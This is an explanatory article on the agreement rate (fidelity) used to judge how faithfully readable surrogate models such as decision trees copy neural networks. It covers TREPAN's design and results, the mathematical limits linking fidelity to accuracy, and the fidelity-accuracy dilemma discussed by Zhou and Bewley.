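# Agreement rate as a measure of how faithfully a surrogate model copies a neural network

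## What is a surrogate model, and what does its agreement rate measure?

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a more complicated one, so that people can study the simple model instead. The complicated model is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. The surrogate is something a person can read, such as a small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. Researchers measure how well the surrogate imitates the original by giving both models the same inputs and calculating the share on which they return the same answer. This share is the agreement rate, which most of the literature calls fidelity.

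### Classifiers, trees and rules

The models are mostly classifiers, which take a description of a case and return one label from a fixed set. For example, a classifier might take a patient's age, blood pressure and test results and return "heart disease" or "no heart disease". A training algorithm fits the classifier to examples with their true labels. Researchers keep some examples out of training as a test set, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. The model's accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly.

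A decision tree is a classifier that applies a branching series of tests. Each internal node tests the input (is the blood pressure above 140?), and each outcome leads to another internal node or to a leaf, which carries a label. A tree of depth three applies at most three tests to any input, and with yes-or-no tests it has at most eight leaves, so it fits on a page. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf amounts to one rule of the form IF the first condition holds AND the second AND so on, THEN this label, as Nicolaus Copernicus University's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* explains. A rule list puts such rules in order and gives each input the label from the first rule whose conditions it meets.

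Decision trees are easy to read, but a neural network trained on the same data is often better at the task. On records of 303 heart-disease patients, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, found that networks labelled 84.5% of test patients correctly, compared with 71.0% for trees that the standard C4.5 algorithm grew from the same data. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, separates two reasons for training a model, which are to perform a task and to learn something about the data. A network may serve the first purpose well and the second hardly at all. One proposed solution is a surrogate, where the network keeps performing the task and people read a tree that copies it. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* works through the trade-off between accuracy and readability for car-insurance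 pricing.

### Fitting a surrogate to the original model's labels

Call the network, or whatever model needs explaining, the original model. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the original model on every input and record the label it gives.
3. Choose a readable kind of model and fit it to the recorded labels.
4. Run both models on inputs that played no part in step 3, and compare their labels.

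For the first step, Politecnico di Torino (2024) allows either the original model's training data or a new data set with the same distribution. The second and third steps take very little code. In the Python example in *ReasonX* (2026), the program trains a small neural network on a set of inputs and their true labels, uses the network to label the same inputs, and trains a decision tree of depth three at most on the network's labels. The only difference from training an ordinary tree is that the network's labels replace the true ones.

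Because of that swap, the true labels are not used after step 2. If the network labels a sick patient healthy, the patient enters the surrogate's training data as healthy, and a surrogate that repeats the mistake has copied the network correctly. The procedure also doesn't require knowledge of the original model's internals, so it works just as well when that model is a forest of several hundred decision trees.

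This kind of surrogate is called global because it has to reproduce the original model over its whole input range. A local surrogate covers only inputs near a single case. *ReasonX* builds one by generating inputs close to that case, labelling them with the original model and fitting a tree to the labelled inputs. The resulting explanation holds only for that case.

The fourth step uses held-out inputs, as accuracy measurements do, because a surrogate can memorise the original model's labels. How much this matters depends on the data. *Comparing Methods to Extract the Knowledge from Neural Networks* (Fuller and Wilson, 2005) tested two methods of extracting rules on 30,000 synthetic bank records. The rules from one method matched their network on every training record and, on average, on more than 5,998 of 6,000 test records. This gap is negligible, but the rules were learned from 24,000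 records with only five features each. A surrogate trained on a few hundred patients with dozens of measurements each could memorise the labels far more easily.

### The formula and the agreement table

Write *f* for the original model, *g* for the surrogate and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the *n* evaluation inputs. The agreement rate is

F = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The sum therefore counts the inputs on which the labels match, and dividing by *n* turns the count into a share.

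Suppose a bank's network labels loan applications "will repay" or "will default", and an analyst trains a small decision tree, the surrogate, to predict the network's labels. Both models then label 100 new applications, and the network gives each label to 50 of them. An agreement table counts the applications by the network's label (rows) and the tree's label (columns).

| | Surrogate: repay | Surrogate: default | Total |
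|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model: repay** | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| **Original model: default** | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| **Total** | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The two models agree on the 44 applications in the top left cell and the 42 in the bottom right cell, which lie on the table's diagonal. Each of these 86 applications adds 1 to the sum in the formula and each of the other 14 adds 0, so F = (44 + 42)/100 = 0.86. With ten labels, the table would have ten rows and ten columns, and F would still be the sum of the diagonal cells divided by the total.

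The table doesn't depend on whether any applicant repaid, so F would be 0.86 whether the network was wrong about 5 of the 100 applicants or 40 of them.

F also doesn't show how the disagreements are split between the two classes. A second tree might agree with the network on all 50 "default" applications and on 36 of the 50 "repay" ones. Its agreement rate would also be 0.86, but all 14 disagreements would be loans that the network would grant and the tree would refuse. A bank would want to know which of the two trees it had, and it would need the full table to find out.

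The formula is symmetric, so swapping *f* and *g* doesn't change the value. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports the fidelity of a deep network to its tree, rather than of the tree to the network, but the arithmetic is the same. The reversed wording fits because the method trains the network to stay close to small trees. The average agreement was 89%. The paper treats a perfect score as undesirable, on the grounds that a network that always agrees with its tree has learned nothing the tree could not express.

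F = 1 on a test set means only that the models gave the same labels to those *n* inputs, and they may still disagree on other inputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this empirical fidelity from methods that require g(x) = f(x) for every input in the domain. Such methods exist when the original model is a forest: Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any forest can be compiled into one tree of minimal size that computes exactly the same function. They also showed that checking whether a given tree matches a given forest everywhere is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in all cases. The agreement rate remains practical because it only requires counting matches on a sample.

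### One quantity, several names

In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) expresses fidelity as one minus the probability that the rules and the network give different labels to a test input. This equals the agreement rate, so if the rules and the network differ on 14 of 100 inputs, they agree on the other 86. The probability of a mismatch is the surrogate's misclassification rate when the network's labels are treated as correct.

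With that proviso, the agreement rate is an accuracy, and many authors call it one. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, define "surrogate fidelity" by the formula above and describe it as accuracy. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) uses "fidelity" and "accuracy" interchangeably, with a footnote to warn readers. Software encourages the habit, because a programmer can compute the agreement rate by passing the network's labels to an ordinary accuracy function in place of the true ones. In a 2022 GitHub discussion, a developer of one explanation library described this arrangement and called it a "replication measure". When the original model is a large network that scores hundreds of labels, the usual term is top-1 agreement, where "top-1" means the label with the highest score.

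The names cause little confusion except when someone writes that a surrogate has "92% accuracy". This may mean that the surrogate labels 92% of cases correctly, or that it matches the network on 92% of them, and the two rates can differ widely. Readers can tell which is meant by checking whether the author compared the surrogate's labels with the correct labels or with the network's.

### Surrogates of numerical outputs

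Some models return a number instead of a label: a price, a temperature, a probability. Exact matches between two such models are rare even when they are nearly identical, so a count of matches is useless. The common replacement is R²,

R² = 1 − Σ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the average of the original model's outputs. R² equals 1 when the surrogate reproduces every output and 0 when it does no better than repeating the average, a built-in baseline that the agreement rate lacks. *TreeSurrogate*, a function in the R programming language that fits a tree of depth two by default, reports a measure of this kind for its trees. Other choices exist, and Munoz and colleagues use an average relative error.

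Many classifiers compute a probability and then turn it into a label, so a surrogate can be compared with them on either. Suppose the network gives an applicant a 51% chance of repaying and the surrogate gives 99%. With a cut-off at 50% the labels agree, though the network was almost undecided and the surrogate was nearly certain. Comparing the probabilities reveals the difference. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) compared the log-odds of 32 clinical models and their surrogates, where log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. The language model could only query the clinical models, and its surrogates were closer to the originals than an analyst's in 28 of the 32 cases by R² and in 29 by the average absolute difference. They were least faithful to the neural networks,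 which surprised the researchers, who had expected tree-based models to be the hardest to describe. Even for these networks, the lowest R² was 0.923. R² does not measure how many labels would change at a given cut-off.

### Four criteria and two routes

The standard framework for judging such models comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Their subject was rule extraction, the older name for turning a trained network into readable rules, and they proposed four measures of the quality of the result. Zhou gives the definitions in the form that later work uses:

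- **Accuracy** is the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly.
- **Fidelity** is the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same classification.
- **Consistency** holds when rules from different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way.
- **Comprehensibility** depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

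Consistency gets the least attention of the four. Fuller and Wilson leave it out of their list. Munoz and colleagues have a similar measure of how steadily a surrogate relies on the same features when trained on different random samples of the data.

Surrogates that copy a network more faithfully tend to be harder to understand. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) note in *DeforestVis* that decision trees quickly become deep when they have to copy a complex model accurately, and cite surrogates of image-recognition networks that were hundreds of levels deep. A person can't read a tree that large, so an agreement rate means little without the size of the surrogate that achieved it.

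Andrews and colleagues also sorted the extraction methods by translucency, their term for how far a method looks inside the network. Decompositional methods read the weights. The SUBSET algorithm, for example, takes one unit at a time, looks for combinations of incoming weights that together exceed the unit's threshold, and makes a rule out of each. A later stage joins the rules for single units into rules for the whole network. The search needs much more computation as inputs are added, because the number of combinations doubles with each one. A unit with 20 inputs has 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576.

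Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. The four-step procedure above is pedagogical, and so is TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm for growing trees from a network's outputs. Andrews and colleagues called methods that mix the two approaches eclectic. DIMLP, the method that produced the near-perfect match in Fuller and Wilson's experiment, is eclectic. It takes candidate boundaries between the classes from the weights of the network's first layer, then uses the training examples and the network's outputs for them to work out which boundaries matter.

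Calculating the agreement rate requires only the surrogate's labels and the network's labels, so it applies to rules from either route. Comparing methods by it takes more care, because they may be copying different networks. On Fuller and Wilson's test data, DIMLP's rules matched their network on more than 99.9% of records, while the rules from Fan and Li's method matched theirs on about 90%. But DIMLP works only on a specially designed network, and Fan and Li's method copied an ordinary one. On one of the two data sets, DIMLP's network classified only 81% of test records correctly, compared with 96% for the ordinary network.

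## How did TREPAN build a tree for fidelity, and what did it achieve?

TREPAN ("trees parroting networks") is an algorithm that grows a decision tree to copy a trained network. Craven and Shavlik used the agreement rate to judge the finished tree, and the algorithm itself uses an estimate of that rate to determine which part of the tree to grow next. Like other pedagogical methods, TREPAN needs only the network's labels, so it works regardless of the network's structure or training.

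### Making up inputs for the network to label

Algorithms such as C4.5 divide the training examples at every test, so little data remains near the bottom of a tree. If 270 patients start at the top and each test halves them, about 17 remain after four tests, and the algorithm has to choose the fifth test using only those 17. TREPAN avoids this shortage by making up more patients. A made-up patient has no true diagnosis, but TREPAN needs only the network's label, and the network can label any input. Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle for this reason.

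TREPAN first has the network relabel the training examples. If fewer than a set minimum reach a node, it generates additional inputs, called queries, to make up the difference. The minimum was 1,000 in the first experiments, so a node with 17 examples would receive 983 queries before TREPAN chose a test for it.

To make its queries resemble real cases, TREPAN models how each feature varies in the training data. For a feature with a few possible values, it counts how often each value occurs. For a continuous feature such as blood pressure, it uses kernel density estimation, which places a bell curve over every observed value and averages the curves. It then draws a random value for each feature from these distributions.

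A query must also satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree to the node. For example, if the path requires blood pressure above 140 and chest pain during exercise, TREPAN sets the chest-pain feature to "yes", draws a blood pressure from the part of the distribution above 140, and draws the other features as usual.

This procedure draws each feature separately, although the features of real patients are related, so a made-up patient can combine values that rarely or never occur together. The version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis reduces this problem by re-estimating the feature distributions from the training examples that reach a node, if those examples differ significantly from the ones higher up the tree.

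### Choosing the test at a node

Each test in a C4.5 tree uses one feature. TREPAN can also use m-of-n tests, which hold when at least *m* of *n* listed conditions are true. For example, "2 of {a, b, c}" holds when at least two of the three conditions are true. A tree that tests one condition at a time needs five internal nodes to express this.

TREPAN finds these tests by a stepwise search. It starts with the single condition that best separates the network's labels, judged by the same kind of measure C4.5 uses. It then tries adding a condition, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one, and keeps the changes that separate the labels better. For example, it can move from the condition "a" to "1 of {a, b}" (a or b) or to "2 of {a, b}" (a and b).

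The heart-disease tree in Craven's thesis begins with a test of this kind. The test lists ten conditions, including female sex, no chest pain during exercise and a normal resting electrocardiogram, and the tree labels a patient healthy if at least four of them hold. The test occupies one node, but a reader has to keep all ten conditions in mind. One of them, a fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl, is surprising as evidence of a healthy heart.

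These tests also make it harder to draw queries, because a query can satisfy them in several ways. Craven gives the example of a path that requires x₁ > 0.4 and at least one of two further conditions, x₁ < 0.6 or x₂ = true. If x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it falls below 0.6 in one third of the cases where it exceeds 0.4. If x₂ is true half the time, TREPAN chooses which condition to enforce in proportion to these probabilities, the first with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. It then draws the remaining values at random.

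### Choosing which node grows next

C4.5 can finish one branch before it starts another, because it has no fixed number of tests to share out among the branches. TREPAN limits the size of the tree, so a test that it adds to one branch is a test that another branch cannot have. It keeps the unfinished nodes in a queue and always expands the one with the highest score:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

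Here reach(n) is the share of all inputs that arrive at node *n*, and fidelity(n) is the share of those inputs on which the tree gives the network's label. TREPAN estimates both from the training examples and the queries.

Suppose a half-grown tree has two unfinished nodes. Node A receives 40% of all inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of them. Node B receives 10% of all inputs and agrees with the network on 70% of them.

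- f(A) = 0.40 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.020
- f(B) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.030

TREPAN expands B because its score is higher (0.030 against 0.020 for A), although A receives four times as many inputs. A node's score is the share of all inputs that reach it and get different labels from the tree and the network. If the tree agrees with the network everywhere else, its agreement rate is 1 − 0.020 − 0.030 = 0.95. Perfect tests below B would raise this to 0.98, and perfect tests below A to 0.97. The score is therefore the most that further growth at a node could add to the agreement rate.

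The actual gain is usually smaller. Suppose B's two children receive 6% and 4% of all inputs and agree with the network on 95% and 90% of the inputs they receive. Their scores are 0.003 and 0.004, so TREPAN expands A next.

### Stopping

TREPAN makes a node a leaf when there is high confidence that the network gives the same label to nearly all the inputs reaching it. In the first experiments, this meant 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs share a label. Craven gives the number of inputs required as z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the share of exceptions allowed and z depends on the confidence level. With ε = 0.05 and z = 1.645, this is 52 inputs, and if they don't all have the same label, the node stays in the queue.

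Growth also stops when the tree reaches its maximum size, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes. A tree of that size has at most 16 leaves.

Neither rule guarantees any particular agreement rate, and Craven lists this among TREPAN's main limitations. He looked for guarantees in probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, where a typical result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned model has an error rate of at most ε. When the labels come from a network, this becomes a guarantee that the agreement rate is at least 1 − ε, with the same probability. The guarantee holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the training examples, and the inputs that TREPAN generates only approximate the real distribution. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, a later algorithm that uses this theory to estimate how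 many examples and internal nodes a tree needs.

### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets. One was the heart-disease records described earlier, and another was the voting records of 435 members of the US House of Representatives, used to predict each member's party. The other two contained DNA sequences, with 468 examples for recognising promoters (the sites where a cell starts to copy a gene) and 20,000 for recognising regions that code for proteins.

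The experiments used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The protein-coding data was split into four parts instead. The networks had a single layer of at most 40 hidden units (the units between the inputs and the outputs). The baselines were C4.5 and ID2-of-3, an algorithm that grows trees with m-of-n tests. Both are label-trained, meaning they learned from the true labels without using the network.

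| Data set | TREPAN agreement rate | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% |

On all four data sets, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, although TREPAN learned only from the network's labels. The differences were statistically significant on every data set except promoters.

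The promoter tree agreed with its network on 85.7% of test sequences but gave the true label on 87.6%. With only two labels, this can happen only if the tree corrects more of the network's mistakes than it repeats. The gap is only about nine of the 468 sequences, but it shows that a surrogate's accuracy can't be inferred from its agreement rate, or vice versa.

The table has no agreement rates for C4.5 or ID2-of-3. A tree trained on the labels also agrees with the network on many inputs, because both are often right, so we can't tell from the 94.1% agreement on heart disease how much TREPAN gained by copying the network.

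TREPAN's trees were small, averaging between 9.2 and 11.8 internal nodes. The difference in size from C4.5's trees was largest for protein coding, where C4.5 used 155 nodes and TREPAN used 10. But m-of-n tests combine several conditions in one node, so the comparison is less favourable to TREPAN when conditions are counted instead. TREPAN's promoter trees had 23.8 conditions on average, compared with 11.2 for C4.5.

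*Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction*, a study by other researchers, compared four extraction methods on three real credit-scoring data sets. TREPAN was one of the three methods that produced very concise results with high predictive accuracy.

### Larger trees and harder tasks

Craven's thesis repeated the experiment with more data and larger trees. TREPAN now considered at least 10,000 inputs before choosing a test, and its trees could have up to 31 internal nodes. It also held back 10% of the training data and, from the successively larger trees it grew, returned the one that agreed with the network most often on that data.

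Craven added two data sets. In NETtalk, the task is to predict the stress of a letter in an English word from the letters around it, with five possible labels. The other task was to diagnose faults in local telephone lines, with three possible labels. The original model for the telephone task was an ensemble that combined the predictions of 20 networks and had more than 10,000 parameters on average.

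| Data set | Original model's accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 91.3% | 96.8% |

(The thesis also gives 97.7% for voting in a later summary, without explaining the difference.)

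*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes TREPAN as limited to two labels, but the NETtalk and telephone results contradict this.

Agreement rose on all four of the original data sets, by between 0.9 and 3.4 percentage points. Craven changed several settings at once, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them. The promoter tree now matched its network's predictions more often than the true labels, but it was harder to read. It had 105.5 conditions on average, compared with 23.8 in the first experiment and 7 for C4.5. Craven attributes this to the promoter networks giving significant weight to many of their 57 features, so that no small tree can describe them well.

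The telephone result shows that a tree can have a high agreement rate with a model and still often be wrong. The ensemble was wrong on 34.7% of the test cases, and the tree disagreed with it on only 10.7%, so the tree gave the same wrong diagnosis as the ensemble on at least 24%. A technician who used the tree to learn about telephone faults would also learn the ensemble's errors.

### Which parts of TREPAN mattered?

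Craven then removed or replaced one part of the algorithm at a time and measured how the agreement rate changed as the trees grew to 31 nodes.

Without m-of-n tests, trees with the same number of nodes agreed with the network less often on most of the data sets. The effect was strongest for promoters, where a tree with a single m-of-n test agreed with the network more often than much larger trees with ordinary tests. Comparing trees by number of nodes somewhat favours m-of-n tests, because it ignores how many conditions each node contains.

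When TREPAN learned only from the training examples, without queries, its agreement with the network clearly fell on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. Agreement changed little on voting or protein coding, and Craven attributes the protein-coding result to the large training set, which left less for queries to add. On the telephone data, agreement rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Many telephone features depend on one another, and TREPAN's made-up cases ignored most of these dependencies, so with queries it learned from faults that don't resemble real ones.

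Agreement also depended on how TREPAN drew its queries. When Craven drew feature values evenly across their range, agreement fell considerably on the heart disease, NETtalk and telephone fault data sets. Modelling the feature distributions again at individual nodes made almost no difference on any data set. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), Dancey and colleagues later used TREPAN's sampling method to build a different kind of tree, and Faifer and colleagues added new ways of generating artificial examples.

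Replacing the priority score had the least effect. Craven compared TREPAN with a version that grows the tree one complete level at a time, from 1 node to 3, 7, 15 and 31, and the two had similar agreement rates on all six data sets. The score is the part of TREPAN that most directly targets fidelity, but it barely increased fidelity in these tests. The score's practical benefit is that TREPAN can stop at any number of nodes, while the level-by-level version can stop only at the end of a level.

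The high agreement rates therefore seem to come mainly from the expressive tests and, on some data sets, from the extra inputs. The score might matter more for a network that is simple over most of its input range and complicated in one small region, since an unbalanced tree would suit such a network better. None of the six tasks seems to have involved a network like that.

### Where the tree and the network disagree

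An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, whether the network strongly favoured its label or barely preferred it. Two further experiments in the thesis tested which inputs the tree and the network disagreed on. Both used networks that other researchers had built with no plan to extract a tree from them.

The first network predicted the daily change in the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. Craven used TREPAN to copy only the direction of the prediction, up or down. Agreement reached about 80% with a single node and hardly improved as the tree grew. However, when Craven simulated trading on the predictions over the 216 test days, the tree's profits and losses followed the network's closely. According to Craven, most of the network's predictions were close to zero and often changed sign. The tree missed many of these small changes but captured the large predicted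 movements, which matter most for profit.

The second network controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. Crites and Barto had trained it for 60,000 hours of simulated time, and it outperformed the best hand-designed control methods. In each situation, the network estimated the long-run reward, called a Q value, of stopping at the next floor and of continuing, and took the action with the higher value. The reward was higher when passengers waited less.

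Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours in which passengers only travelled down, and recorded 16,623 situations and the network's action in each. TREPAN produced a tree with just four internal nodes. The tree's first test sends the car on without stopping if any of several conditions holds, such as the car heading up to any floor from the second to the seventh.

Craven tested the tree on new situations under three traffic patterns. It agreed with the network on 89.4% of situations with downward traffic only, the pattern it had learned from. Agreement was slightly higher on the two unfamiliar patterns, at 90.8% with traffic in both directions and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic.

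Craven then plotted the two Q values for a random sample of the downward-traffic situations, with separate plots for agreements and disagreements. The disagreements clustered tightly around the line where the two values are equal. When one action had a clearly higher Q value, the tree nearly always chose the same action as the network. So most of the disagreements, which made up 10.6% of cases, were in situations where the network's Q values implied that the choice made little difference.

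This is good evidence that the tree captured the main pattern of the network's behaviour. But the network's estimates could be wrong, and Craven did not let the tree control the elevators, so the plots don't show how long passengers would have waited. He suggested adding a third label, "either", for situations where the network has no strong preference. The tree would then show readers where the network's choice is close to arbitrary, and a near-tie would no longer count as a failure to copy it.

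## How does fidelity differ from accuracy, and when do they conflict?

A surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can differ only because the original model makes mistakes. If the original were right about every input, matching its labels would be the same as matching the true labels.

### How far apart can they be?

Take an original model that labels a share *a* of the test inputs correctly and a surrogate that labels a share *b* correctly. Each input then belongs to one of four groups, whose shares add up to 1:

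- *p*: both models are right
- *q*: only the original model is right
- *r*: only the surrogate is right
- *s*: both models are wrong

So a = p + q and b = p + r. With two classes, each input has only one wrong label, so two models that are both wrong must agree. The agreement rate is therefore F = p + s.

The models disagree on the remaining inputs, so 1 − F = q + r. The gap between their accuracies is a − b = q − r. Neither *q* nor *r* can be negative, so their difference is never larger than their sum, and |a − b| ≤ 1 − F. This gives an upper limit on F. The lower limit comes from a + b − 1, which equals p − s and for the same reason can't be larger in size than p + s. Together:

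|a + b − 1| ≤ F ≤ 1 − |a − b|

With three or more classes, the upper limit stays the same but the lower limit changes, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If a patient has bronchitis, one model might predict "asthma" and the other "pneumonia". The models must still agree wherever both are right, which is at least a + b − 1 of the inputs, so the lower limit is max(0, a + b − 1).

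The two lower limits differ only when *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. This is rare with two classes, because at least one model would have to be right less than half the time, but it is common with a hundred. A network that names the species of 45% of plants correctly and a surrogate that does so for 40% might not agree on a single plant, but the two-class formula would wrongly give a minimum agreement of 15%.

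These limits also mean that fidelity and the surrogate's accuracy never differ by more than the original model's error rate, or |F − b| ≤ 1 − a. If a network is right 99% of the time and its surrogate 80% of the time, fidelity must lie between 79% and 81%, so reporting it adds almost no information beyond the surrogate's accuracy.

TREPAN's results show how much room the limits leave for less accurate networks. Craven and Shavlik did not calculate the limits, but we can do so from the accuracies they published. On the heart-disease data, the network was right on 84.5% of test patients and the tree on 81.8%, so their agreement had to lie between 66.3% and 97.3%. It was 94.1%, close to the upper limit. On the promoter data, accuracies of 90.6% and 87.6% allow agreement between 78.2% and 97.0%, and the observed 85.7% is in the lower half of that range. Each tree was about three points less accurate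 than its network, but the heart-disease tree was a much closer copy than the promoter tree.

With two classes, *a*, *b* and F also determine the size of all four groups. Adding F = p + s to a + b − 1 = p − s gives p = (F + a + b − 1)/2, and the other shares follow by subtraction. This table applies the formula to the same two data sets, with rounding in the last digit:

| Share of test examples | Heart disease | Promoters |
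|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Only the network right | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Only the tree right | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Both wrong | 13.9% | 3.8% |

The heart-disease network misclassified 15.5% of patients. The tree made the same mistake for 13.9% of all patients, so it repeated roughly nine in ten of the network's errors. The promoter tree repeated only about four in ten of its network's errors and gave the correct label for the rest.

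### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Zhou encountered the conflict between fidelity and accuracy in an algorithm that he and two colleagues published in 2003. One configuration extracted rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, while another produced rules with high accuracy and moderate fidelity. The 2003 paper did not say which configuration people should prefer, and Zhou found it hard to choose using the four standard criteria, which include both fidelity and accuracy.

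Zhou considers a new test example that the network labels wrongly. Changing the extracted rules to give the network's label improves their fidelity but lowers their accuracy, and changing them to give the true label does the reverse. An extraction algorithm may encounter many such examples without any sign that the network is wrong, and on each one it must lose either fidelity or accuracy. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

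The original model's error rate limits how much fidelity and accuracy can conflict. A surrogate can both match the original model and be correct on inputs that the original labels correctly, but it can do at most one of these on inputs that the original labels wrongly. If the original model has accuracy *a*, and the surrogate has accuracy *b* and fidelity *F*, then *F* + *b* ≤ 1 + *a*. A surrogate that copies the original perfectly has accuracy *a*, and one that is always correct has fidelity *a*, so perfecting one measure lowers the other by at most 1 − *a*. This is one percentage point for a network that is 99% accurate, but almost 35 points for the telephone-fault ensemble in Craven's thesis, which was only 65.3% accurate.

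Most real surrogates fall short of this limit, and below it fidelity and accuracy do not conflict. TREPAN's heart-disease tree had F + b = 1.759 when the maximum was 1.845, and the promoter tree had 1.733 out of 1.906. The shortfall comes entirely from inputs on which only the network was right, because a disagreement there lowers both the tree's fidelity and its accuracy. Such inputs made up about 73% of the disagreements on heart disease and 60% on promoters. A better tree could have scored higher on both measures.

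The larger trees in Craven's thesis show both situations. On heart disease, their fidelity was 1.9 points higher than that of the smaller trees, and their accuracy was 1.4 points higher. On promoters, fidelity was 3.4 points higher but accuracy was 0.2 points lower. By the formula above, the larger promoter tree repeated about 59% of its network's errors, up from about 40%. It gained accuracy on examples the network got right but lost slightly more by copying additional mistakes. The fall in accuracy is only about one sequence out of 468, so the clearer result is that a considerable gain in fidelity did not improve accuracy.

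A surrogate with 100% fidelity must have the same accuracy as the network. The algorithm in *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a whole network into an equivalent rule list, and the full list has exactly the network's test accuracy. A shorter list made from a subset of the rules is easier to read but slightly less accurate. Full fidelity helped accuracy here because the network was more accurate than the comparison trees on most of the data sets. Zhou points out that fidelity can also hurt accuracy, since several researchers had extracted rules more accurate than the network they came from. Making these rules more faithful would eventually lower their accuracy to the network's.

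### Which measure should people use?

Zhou resolves the conflict by asking what the rules are for. If people want an accurate model that they can read, the network is only a tool for producing it, and he calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks. The rules don't need to behave like the network, so he would judge them on accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, not fidelity. The more accurate configuration is then better. If people want to understand a trained network, he calls it rule extraction *for* neural networks and would judge the rules on fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Here he considers accuracy useless. He also considers rules that are more accurate than the network undesirable, because people can't learn from them how the network actually works.

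He thinks the first purpose is the main one. No learning method is best at every task, so people choose a network when it is more accurate on theirs, and they extract rules to keep that accuracy in a readable form. If another method were more accurate, they should use it instead. Much of the later work on explanation has the other purpose, because the network stays in use and people want to know what it does.

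Later papers also separate fidelity from accuracy. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) classes earlier work on extracting rules from forests of trees under accuracy. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) reports fidelity because it aims to mimic the original model, and notes that its method could be adapted to study accuracy.

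Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, restates the dilemma for explainable AI, which grew out of work like rule extraction. He agrees with Zhou that there is no coherent halfway point. People should optimise for accuracy if the readable model will replace the original, and for fidelity if the original will stay in use. He goes further than Zhou by calling it "an actively bad result" when a surrogate built for explanation is more accurate than the original, because it may hide the original's limitations.

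Bewley focuses mainly on agents, which are programs that make a series of decisions, such as how to steer a simulated car. There is no list of correct actions to check an agent against, so people judge it by its total reward or how often it fails. Each action also affects which situations the agent meets next, so a small difference between the original and its copy can lead them into quite different situations.

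A surrogate can copy a network's decisions closely and still perform worse at the task. Researchers trained a type of decision tree to copy a network that played a Mario game. As the tree grew, its average reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and doubling its size by going from depth six to depth seven brought no improvement. When Bewley and colleagues trained trees to copy car-driving programs, the largest trees matched the original's decisions on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. An agreement rate of 99.9% therefore doesn't ensure that a tree can take over the task. Bewley thinks a surrogate built for explanation should never be used that way. By that standard, Craven was right to compare the elevator tree with its network on recorded situations without letting it run the elevators.

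### Does accuracy tell an auditor anything?

I think Zhou and Bewley are right that accuracy should not be a goal when the purpose is explanation. Rewarding the surrogate for avoiding the original model's mistakes would make it a worse explanation. But that doesn't mean accuracy is useless.

An auditor may want to know which patients a hospital's network mislabels and why. The heart-disease tree would help, because it repeats about nine in ten of the network's errors, and the auditor can follow each of these patients' paths through the tree. The promoter tree would be much less helpful, since it gives the correct label for about six in ten of the sequences that its network gets wrong. The auditor could tell from the agreement rates, 94.1% for the heart-disease tree and 85.7% for the promoter tree, that the first is the better copy, but not that the promoter tree fails to copy most of its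 network's errors. Working that out also requires the accuracies of the network and the tree.

Bewley's warning about surrogates that are too accurate supports the same conclusion. An auditor would want to detect a surrogate that hides the original's limitations, which requires measuring the accuracy of both models.

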